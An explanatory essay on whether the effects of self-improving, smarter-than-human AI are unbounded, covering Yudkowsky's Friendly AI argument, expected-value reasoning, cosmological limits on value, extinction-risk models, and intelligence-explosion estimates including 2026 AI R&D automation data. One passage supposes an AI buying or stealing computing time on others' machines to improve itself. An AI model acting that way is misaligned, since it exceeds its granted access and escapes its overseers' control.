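# Whether the Impact of Smarter-than-Human AI Should Be Assumed Arbitrarily Large, and What Prudence Then Requires

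## The argument and the terms it uses

An old argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, starts from how much a very capable AI might change and ends with what people should do before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky (2001) stated the starting point in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. If people succeed in building an AI that benefits them, he wrote, the good consequences can be "arbitrarily large, depending on how powerful a Friendly AI is", and if they fail, the bad consequences are also arbitrarily large. Both grow the farther one looks ahead, and the future of humanity is ultimately at stake.

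Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote this for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By "Friendly AI" he meant AI that makes plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people rather than harm them, and he wanted it to stay friendly however capable it became. He thought it might quickly become very capable, since it could improve its own design, add hardware, and run on transistors, which are much faster than neurons. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard might work well for a while and then fail completely.

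### Recursive self-improvement

The expectation goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good did not offer the idea as a warning.

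The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first such machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same holds for each machine that follows. If each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

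Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including its successors, and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, compares this process to a family in the Harvard Gazette article *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* People ask a current AI to create a better one, its child, then ask the child to create a child of its own, and so on.

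The term "recursive self-improvement" can refer to more than a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts arrangements in which AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure all take part. An improvement is recursive only if it makes the system better at building AI, so an AI that gets better at chess doesn't qualify if its ability to build AI stays the same. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this point to Yudkowsky's early writing, in which the capacity to improve must itself grow.

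"Easier to find" means easier than the next improvement would have been without the last one. The remaining improvements may still be getting harder to find for other reasons, and the process may slow down and stop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) therefore counts a process as recursive self-improvement even if its gains soon fizzle out.

Writers disagree about how much an AI must do alone for the process to count as recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found the term used both for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology so far, and for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In October 2026 the AI researcher Vincent Conitzer joined a working group trying to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead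 with recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that the members soon found they had to settle what the term meant. Does the process count if people still carry out some steps, or if they only supply hardware and approve what the AI proposes? On the definition above, it counts in both cases, so long as the improvements feed back into the search for more.

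An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, meaning recursive self-improvement fast enough to carry AI far beyond human ability in a short time. Some definitions are stricter still, such as that of Cunningham and colleagues, who reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. That definition already includes unlimited capability, so anyone who adopts it cannot cite an intelligence explosion as independent evidence that the effects of AI have no limit. The looser definition leaves open whether those effects are limited.

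### Probability, expected value and utility

Nobody can estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion by counting past ones, so the probability is usually a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident someone is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that something is the case has a degree of belief of 0.8. Her degrees of belief in all the possibilities should add up to 1, so her degree of belief that it is not the case should be 0.2.

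To decide what to do, she also needs to know how much each outcome matters. A utility function is a numerical scale of how good outcomes are. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When the values come from a utility function, the usual name is expected utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it as

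EU(A) = Σ P<sub>A</sub>(o) × U(o)

where A is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P<sub>A</sub>(o) is the probability of outcome o if one does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The theory that goes with the formula tells people to choose the action with the highest total.

The same article works through a decision about whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry but having to carry the umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and staying dry with free hands scores 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so one should take it. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so one should leave it. An expected-value argument therefore needs more than a ranking. Someone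 who agrees that the loss of humanity's future is worse than a motorway pile-up must still put a figure on how much worse, and that figure may decide the conclusion. The formula also leaves open whether the utility function is bounded, meaning that scores have an upper and a lower limit.

Yudkowsky's text contains a calculation of this kind. It compares two futures. In one, an AI controls traffic and holds in its hands the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians. In the other, an AI far beyond human ability commands advanced nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, and has the power to affect billions of lives. On a strictly arithmetical reckoning, he writes, a mere 0.1% chance of the second future should weigh as much as certainty of the first. He gives no exact figures, but round ones show how the sum works. Take six billion people, about the population of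 the world in 2001, and six million road users:

0.001 × 6,000,000,000 = 6,000,000

1 × 6,000,000 = 6,000,000

The probability at which the two futures carry equal weight is the smaller stake divided by the larger. If the powerful AI also decided the fate of later generations, and one counted six trillion lives instead of six billion, a one-in-a-million chance would be enough for it to carry the same weight as the traffic controller. If the larger stake has no limit, this probability can be arbitrarily small. Expected-value reasoning then runs into the problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast outcome determines the choice.

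The sum relies on the assumption that value is proportional to the number of lives affected, so that a billion lives count a thousand times as much as a million. It also weighs futures, whereas expected value, as defined above, belongs to actions. Applying the weights to actions requires a second assumption, that a given amount of preparation would do good in proportion to the number of lives affected in each case. If we could do nothing useful about the powerful AI and a great deal about traffic lights, the equal weights would be no reason to divide our effort equally.

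Yudkowsky takes only a qualitative point from the calculation, which is that people choosing which scenarios to prepare for should consider the relative stakes as well as the relative probabilities. He says he is not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, that is, someone who ranks actions purely by adding up the well-being they produce. The 0.1% is not his forecast, since a few pages later he says he thinks the most likely scenario is an extremely powerful AI produced by a very rapid takeoff. His qualitative point is hard to reject, but it does not settle how much the stakes should count, which is what most of the dispute is about.

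### The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky does not set his reasoning out as a formal argument. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. AI may come to exceed human intelligence.
2. Such an AI may then improve itself.
3. Nobody knows of an upper limit on the effects this could have.
4. Preparation should reflect the size of what is possible.
5. So people should take precautions now.

The first two premises use "may", which makes them much easier to defend than a prediction. Chalmers makes the stronger claim that AI far above the human level will come unless what he calls a defeater prevents it, such as a disaster, a lack of will, or a deliberate decision to stop it. Someone who thinks his argument fails can still accept that such AI might come. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers remain divided even on whether recursive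 improvement and intelligence explosions are possible. Rejecting the second premise, though, would require ruling out self-improvement. Doubt that self-improvement will go far, which Cunningham and colleagues support with growth models, bears on the third premise instead.

The third premise is that we know of no limit to the consequences. Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that they can be arbitrarily large, but it doesn't follow, without further argument, that there is no limit just because we know of none. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics limit the speed and intelligence of machines, though he adds that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. Whether the premise still holds depends on how literally one reads "arbitrarily large".

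Premises 1 to 3 concern what could happen, and someone could accept all three without acting any differently. Only the fourth concerns what people ought to do, so the argument needs it to reach a conclusion about action. Chalmers relies on a similar premise when he writes that if there is "even a small chance" of an intelligence explosion, people would do well to think about the forms it might take and whether they can influence the outcome for the better.

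His phrasing also shows that the word "now" in the conclusion is justified only if preparation can change the outcome and delaying it would do some harm. Yudkowsky thought delay would do harm, because under the assumptions he recommended for design, the first version would have to be free of irrecoverable mistakes. The opposite attitude, which Zittrain calls the procrastination principle, is to go ahead and deal with problems as they turn up. He generally praised it in his earlier work on the internet, but told the Harvard Gazette that he is much less certain of it with AI.

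The conclusion also leaves open how much precaution to take. Chalmers asks for thought. The conditions that Conitzer's working group collected ranged from reducing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to make more advanced AI serve what is good for humanity and the world, and meeting all of them might take a very long time. A premise that justifies giving the matter thought may fall well short of justifying a requirement to meet all those conditions, so it matters a good deal why one accepts premise 4. People have supported it in three ways.

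One is worst-case design. A designer of AI should assume the most powerful and independent system, since a design that is safe for that system is likely to be safe for weaker ones. Similarly, an engineer builds a bridge for tanks because a minivan can then cross it too. Yudkowsky calls such an assumption "conservative", and it is justified because it makes the design safe, whether or not it describes the most likely case.

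Another is expected value, which the 0.1% calculation uses. One multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability and gives the outcome attention in proportion to the result. A large enough outcome then deserves preparation even if it is improbable.

The last is a precautionary rule, which calls for protecting against a serious harm before anyone has shown that it is likely. One such rule for AI would require developers to meet a list of conditions, like the one Conitzer's group drew up, before they start recursive self-improvement.

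## What "arbitrarily large" can mean

Yudkowsky made the size of the consequences depend on how powerful the AI is. Taken strictly, he claimed that for any amount of good or harm, an AI of some power would cause more. That could be true even if nobody can ever build an AI of that power, so it tells us little about the actual future until we know how much power is possible. People who apply the phrase to the actual future may mean any of three things:

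1. We know of no limit to the effects.
2. The effects have a limit, but it is enormous.
3. For every number N, however large, there is a positive probability that the effects exceed N.

The argument's third premise claims only the first of these. A sailor who lets out all his rope without touching the bottom knows of no limit to the sea's depth there, but the sea still has a floor. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) writes that the hope is that self-improving software could make many fundamental improvements to itself, but that whether it could make infinitely many is an open question, and some upper bound may exist.

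The claim about every number N concerns degrees of belief, and it also does not imply that there is no limit. Someone may be certain that a limit exists but so unsure where it lies that, for every N, she gives some nonzero probability to effects larger than N. Every outcome she considers possible is finite, yet this is the reading that can make expected values grow without end.

### Capability, physical effects and value

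It also matters whether "arbitrarily large" describes an AI's capability, its physical effects or the value of those effects, because any one of these could be unbounded while the other two are modest.

A machine with unlimited capability can still have limited impact. Yampolskiy notes that checkers can be solved completely, after which no amount of extra intelligence improves play. If a machine could prove theorems of any difficulty but its owners used it only to play checkers, it would affect the world no more than an ordinary perfect checkers program.

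Physical effects can spread without intelligence directing them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, mentions the television signals that leave Earth every day. If the universe's expansion were not accelerating, those signals would keep reaching new galaxies forever, even if they benefited nobody.

Value could be unbounded even within a small area. Suppose a contented person of ordinary abilities never dies and never affects more than a small patch of ground, and each year of her life is worth as much as the last. The total value of her life would eventually exceed any finite number. Anyone with a bounded utility function would deny this, so a view about ethics can settle whether value has a limit even when physics does not.

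Recursive self-improvement most directly concerns capability. A conclusion about value also requires arguing that greater capability would keep producing greater effects, and that greater effects would keep mattering more.

### What physics allows

The universe may be infinite, but on the most widely accepted model of the cosmos we can affect only a finite part of it, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord calculates that a light signal sent from Earth today can only ever reach places now within 16.5 billion light years. Less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe lie within that boundary, and the share is shrinking. In about 150 billion years, even the nearest neighbouring group of galaxies will be too far away to reach. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), long-exposure pictures of the distant sky, like the Hubble Deep Field, mostly show galaxies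 that now lie beyond this boundary, so the light they give off today will never reach us.

The speed of light also limits how fast a civilisation can grow within that sphere. A civilisation spreading in all directions at light speed *c* reaches a volume of (4π/3)(*ct*)³ after time *t*, so the matter available to it grows at most as the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, apply this to economic growth. At 2% a year, world output would be 10<sup>860</sup> times its present size after 100,000 years, roughly the time needed to settle the Milky Way. They compare this with the absurd assumption that people instantly turn the galaxy's whole mass into 4 × 10<sup>40</sup> humans, each producing 10<sup>100</sup> dollars' worth of goods a year. Even then, growth over the same period would average only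 about 0.3% a year.

Computation has limits as well. Every program needs hardware, so Yampolskiy argues that the amount of matter in the universe sets an upper limit on achievable intelligence, though we are far from it. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that 10<sup>134</sup> bits of storage are theoretically available within those 100,000 years. An AI that cared only about the number in its own memory could store one about 3 × 10<sup>133</sup> digits long, but Sandberg and Manheim doubt that any conception of value consists solely of storing huge numbers. They conclude that the value any decision can affect is finite, unless present physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

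That leaves the second reading, on which the effects are finite but enormous. The best-known estimate, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that a civilisation descended from ours might support the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> human lives. He assumed that it would spread through the reachable universe and that most of its people would be minds running on computers. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) observes that, with stakes of that size, a probability of around 10<sup>−30</sup> can determine the result of an expected-value calculation.

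The assumption about computers greatly affects the estimates. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* reports two later estimates that Bostrom made from known physical limits: at least 10<sup>35</sup> human lives, or at least 10<sup>58</sup> if digital persons are possible. Both rely on the same physics, so a factor of 10<sup>23</sup> depends on whether a computer can house a person whose life counts the way a human life does. All these figures are estimates of how many people there could be, and a civilisation able to create 10<sup>58</sup> people might not want to.

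### If present physics is wrong

Ord warns that the model behind his limits is "not settled science", and his boundaries may not hold if the expansion of space turns out not to accelerate. Sandberg and Manheim likewise decline to give the alternatives a probability of zero. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread on *the upper limit of value* puts the chance that we are mistaken about the finitude of physics above 0.1%. He thinks this is far too high to ignore as one might ignore the minuscule chances in Pascal's mugging, and argues that any such chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite.

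The third reading requires only that, for every N, some physical theory with a positive probability would allow effects greater than N. This is hard to deny, because denying it means giving some hypothesis about nature a probability of exactly zero, which no later evidence can raise under the standard way of updating beliefs.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, holds that on standard physical theory most of our actions plausibly have infinitely many effects, both good and bad. Ord's limits alone do not refute this, because a finite region might last forever. Sandberg and Manheim assume that thermodynamics rules out endless value, so the dispute is partly about the very distant future. *On infinite ethics* takes a middle position, holding that infinitely many people may well exist but that causing anything to happen to infinitely many of them "requires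 funkier science".

Doubt about physics therefore supports the third reading, but it does so for every action. If our theories might be wrong in a way that gives AI unlimited effects, they might also be wrong in a way that gives making a cup of tea unlimited effects. Anyone who wants to single out AI for precaution needs a further reason to think AI makes the vast outcomes more likely.

### How large a loss can be

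If only people now alive count, the worst an AI could do by killing is to end about eight billion lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that this leaves out most of the loss. He compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody, and held that the second would be many times worse. One reason is that it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. On this view, the loss from extinction is as large as the value of the future it prevents, so it can be arbitrarily large only if that value is.

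Extinction also does not get worse as the AI gets stronger, since an AI barely able to kill everyone would leave humanity as extinct as one a million times more capable. But computers that could run 10<sup>58</sup> happy minds could presumably run as many miserable ones. That future would be far worse than an empty one, and the amount of suffering in it would grow with the AI's power, as Yudkowsky's claim about failure requires.

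### Persistent risk and the expected future

Estimates such as 10<sup>52</sup> describe what humanity could achieve if it lasted long enough. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely should expect much less. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The probability of surviving *i* centuries is then (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, and the expected value of the future is

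*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect four more centuries, and at 0.1% it can expect 999. The model also shows how weak the third reading may be. Even at a risk of 20%, the probability of surviving more than N centuries is positive for every N, but the expected number is still four.

More surprisingly, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth the same whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. If it starts at 20%, the cut raises our chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, this one and the four expected after it, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk starts at 2%, the cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Even removing this century's risk altogether would be worth just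 one century.

Future centuries might be better than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, Thorstad finds that the same cut from 20% to 18% is worth 4.5 times the present century. If value grows with the cube of time, the fastest that the speed of light allows the amount of matter we can reach to grow, the whole expected future is worth 2,420 present centuries at a constant 20% risk. At ten billion lives per century, that is about 24 trillion lives, far fewer than 10<sup>52</sup>.

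The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. Humanity may be passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which it will be much safer. If the risk stays at 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, the expected future rises from four centuries to about 6,400, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 160 more. The gain is this large only if the dangerous period is short. If it lasts fifty centuries, humanity will probably not survive it whatever we do now, and the same cut again adds only about a tenth of a century.

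Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. People who think the risk is high usually attribute it to powerful new technology, and later technology will probably be more powerful. He considers an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. In that model the risk comes from consumption, but the dangers that most worry these people, such as rogue AI and engineered diseases, come from technology. The result also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, and they may not.

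His critics answer that constant risk is itself a strong assumption. A commenter in the forum thread *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that even a 0.01% risk per century, if independent across centuries, leaves practically no chance of surviving ten billion years, which he finds absurd. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to surviving a billion years.

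Uncertainty about the risk favours the critics. If someone is 90% confident that the risk will always be 20% a century, and 10% confident that it will be one in a million a century from now on, the expected future is about 100,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the hypothesis she thinks unlikely. A commenter in another thread, *the discount rate is not zero*, makes the same point about a more exotic danger: a one-in-*n* chance that a lasting risk exists reduces the expected future far less than a smaller risk that is certain to recur every year. But the low risk must stay low. If one century in every hundred brought back a 20% risk, humanity could expect only four or five hundred centuries, even if the others were perfectly safe.

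Thorstad does not examine the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage such risks. He says the questions this raises are too difficult to address in one paper. They are central to the argument about AI, because an AI powerful enough to keep humanity safe for millions of years is also what would make the expected future so large.

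## Whether self-improvement supports the assumption

If doubt about physics means that every action has some small chance of unlimited effects, anyone who singles out AI has to show that it is more likely to have vast effects than ordinary actions are. The usual evidence is recursive self-improvement. How well it supports the assumption depends on how far the process would go and how much of the resulting capability would turn into effects on the world.

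### The feedback loop

AI research is largely trial and error. Researchers think of a change to a system, write the code, run experiments, and keep the change if it helps. An AI that can do some of this work lets them find the next improvement sooner. They build that improvement into a new system, which is better at research and speeds up the search again.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes that one round of this loop has worked only if the new system can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

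Each round of self-improvement uses up an easy improvement, so the ones that remain tend to be harder. Progress can still speed up if the new system is fast enough to make up for the extra work. Suppose the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last. If the new system works four times as fast, the improvement arrives in half the time. If it works only one and a half times as fast, the improvement takes a third longer. Disagreements about self-improvement are mostly about whether the gains in speed outweigh the growing difficulty, and for how long.

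### A model of the loop

A simple equation captures the disagreement. Let A be capability, and suppose it grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>

Here k sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If p = 1, doubling an AI's capability doubles the rate at which it improves. If p is below 1, the rate less than doubles, and if p is above 1, it more than doubles. Starting from A = 1, with k = 0.5 a year, capability grows as follows:

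| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Whenever p is above 1, capability reaches infinity after 1/(k(p − 1)) years, which in the last column is four.

All three curves are unbounded, so each eventually passes any given number, but they differ in how long that takes. Capability reaches a million times its starting level after about 4,000 years if p = 0.5, after 28 years if p = 1, and in just under 4 years if p = 1.5. Showing that p is below 1 therefore shows that self-improvement is slow, but it would take a separate argument to show that it has a limit.

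The last column also doesn't show that AI could have an infinite effect. When p = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes 14 months, and the forty-first would take 35 seconds, which is too short to train a new system or run a serious experiment. The equation stops being realistic at some point before then, so the infinite result comes from applying it beyond the range where it holds.

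The simplest way to add a limit is to make growth slow down as capability approaches a ceiling, M:

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>(1 − A/M)

With p = 1.5 and a ceiling of 100, capability levels off during the fifth year. With a ceiling of a million, it comes within 1% of the ceiling about three days into the fifth year. After two years, capability is 3.8 in the first case and 4.0 in the second. Someone measuring progress then could hardly tell the two cases apart, although capability ends up ten thousand times higher in the second. Early acceleration can show that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is poor evidence of where capability will level off.

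### Yudkowsky's case and Hanson's objection

Twelve years after he first stated the argument, Yudkowsky identified the central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking one gets by using thinking to build faster computers and better algorithms for thinking.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. When Fermi pulled out a control rod far enough for each neutron to produce 1.0006 new ones on average, the reaction doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction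 would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The example shows how small a difference can separate a process people can supervise from one they can't, though Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody understands AI algorithms well enough to make a similar calculation. The reactor is also a milder case than the one Yudkowsky has in mind. Its neutrons multiplied by a fixed factor, which gives exponential growth (the p = 1 curve), whereas an AI might raise its own factor.

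Yudkowsky considers a range of possibilities. At one end, returns fall off so quickly that reinvestment achieves almost nothing. If *w* units of thinking yield a gain of log(*w*), then 1,000 units yield 6.908, and adding this gain to the original thousand raises the next yield only to 6.915. The other end is an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky argues for starting from human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence don't seem to require exponentially greater effort. People also invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to use these advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its advances to make equivalent improvements to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

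Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison of evolutionary intervals "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns only the path up to human intelligence. Even if each step on that path was no harder than the last, intelligence might have a limit not far above the human level.

He places a view between these extremes that he roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, the world economy already contains billions of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Replacing biological agents with silicon ones gives no obvious reason to expect a different pattern. One AI would also be tiny compared with the whole economy, so for some time most progress in AI would come from everybody else's work rather than the AI's work on itself. Growth would speed up gradually,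 and people would have some chance to react.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI could reinvest much faster than an economy does. It could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other people's computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much an AI could improve through software and existing hardware alone, which the recent estimates try to measure.

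In work that Yudkowsky cites, Hanson predicted that AI would make the world economy double every month to every year. At one doubling a year, output would grow a thousandfold in a decade and reach the physical limits on growth within a few centuries. If Hanson is right, the effects of AI could still be enormous, but no single system would be likely to produce them, and they would arrive less abruptly. His objection therefore matters much more for deciding how to prepare than for estimating how large the effects could be.

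### Why many improvements may add up to little

Thorstad, who argued that persistent risk shrinks the expected future, has also challenged the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and argues that its defenders rely on assumptions about growth that they have not adequately supported.

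Chalmers's sequence of ever more intelligent machines could produce very different total gains in intelligence. Suppose a system scores 100, the first round adds 10 points, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. Every system then designs a better one, forever, but the score never passes 120. Chalmers's argument therefore depends on a further premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in the designers' intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of what they can design.

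Thorstad doubts such premises partly because good ideas tend to get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence for this in industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors. They measure how much a 1% improvement in a technology speeds up the discovery of further improvements if the number of researchers stays the same. This quantity, p in the equation above, is well below 1 in these industries, so companies have needed ever more researchers to keep progress steady.

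But those industries did not produce their own researchers, whereas a better AI can help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a second term to p for the work that AI contributes. Evidence from agriculture bears only on the first term, the direct effect of an improvement on further discovery. If an improvement in algorithms speeds up further discovery by 0.6% directly and by another 0.5% through the abler AI it makes possible, p is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

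Thorstad has a stronger case when he says that this leaves an intelligence explosion unproven. But the argument for precaution requires only that an explosion be possible, and his objections make one less probable without ruling it out. They therefore matter most to someone who argues for precaution from expected value.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

The most detailed attempts to quantify the loop come from Forethought, a research organisation. In its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that if AI automated AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They consider only software, meaning everything that improves AI except additional computing power. The crucial number, *r*, is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling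 of software comes sooner than the last.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated the process in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their scenario begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed from then on. Davidson and Houlden assume software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of 1.2.

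Those median values correspond to p = 1.05 in the equation above, just over the threshold of 1. Since software doubled about every three months before the speed-up, it would reach infinity after about eleven months if nothing stopped it. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the starting point, and they make *r* fall steadily to zero as software approaches them. At the median, progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the doublings and then slows.

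In the simulations, there is about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years' progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. Thirty years' progress in one year would require software to improve by thirty orders of magnitude, or AI research to find a radically different way forward. These results fall between what the sceptics expect and what Yudkowsky expects, though Davidson and Houlden warn that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted".

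How they reach the median of 1.2 shows why. The best data come from computer vision, where software doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the research population. They double this figure because better training methods also make AI more capable, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They reduce it to 3 because computing power would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2 because returns worsen as software matures.

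Small changes to the steps in this estimate alter the conclusion. The first adjustment, a factor of 2, is a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If the factor is 1.7 and the other steps stay the same, the final median is about 1.0, at which progress neither speeds up nor slows down.

The ceiling is more uncertain still. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training their starting system might take about ten thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. They allow for another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement beyond the efficiency of human learning. They reach that range by listing ways the brain falls short of the ideal, such as its slow signals and the limited data it learns from, and they admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. The improvements they envisage are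 also far larger than any on record. The largest they cite is a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2, an early language model.

Hardware may impose a lower ceiling than software does. Cunningham and colleagues describe a deliberately extreme model in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either computing power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If computing power stays at 10, capability can't exceed 100 however good the algorithms become. They mention evidence that recent algorithmic advances have helped mainly on large computers, which suggests that hardware does limit what better algorithms can achieve. But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because they kept getting larger computers and had little reason to look for others.

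Forethought's estimates therefore support the view that AI could become far more capable than people within a few years of automating its own research. Davidson and Houlden assume a ceiling from the start, so the estimates don't support the claim that AI's capability would be unlimited.

### What AI companies observed in 2026

By 2026 researchers had some data from after AI became able to do a good deal of research. In September, the AI company Anthropic announced that its system Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this is AL4 on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work Anthropic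 measured.

Anthropic obtained the figure by examining internal records such as messages between staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI work is risky.

Even an accurate figure would not measure how much faster research is going. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, AI can take on a growing share of research without any sustained loop of improvement. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed. The project goes ten times as fast, and further improvement in the AI's part makes no difference. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, with human review becoming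 the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

Even so, the volume of code has kept rising. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026. In the three months to the end of September, the average amount of code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The filing describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic has a reason to emphasise such a loop because it is selling shares, and 45 times as much code does not imply 45 times as much progress.

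Evidence about the speed of progress is more modest and has changed quickly. In September Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. According to Globaia, the research organisation METR estimated in an assessment dated 5 November 2026 that the speed of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer models that the company had not released. METR also concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

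A doubling of speed is a large effect, but it could happen in two ways. AI may have sped up research once, like raising k from 0.5 to 1 in the equation, after which growth follows the same kind of curve at twice the pace. Or each improvement may be making the next one come faster, which requires p to be above 1. A single measurement of speed can't show which has happened.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out which side of the line AI research is on. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power, and they derive a condition for this with three factors:

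(return to research) × (research gain from more capable AI) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

They take the first factor to be about 1, because algorithms and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third is about 6.5, if one measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a new model scoring one point higher would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

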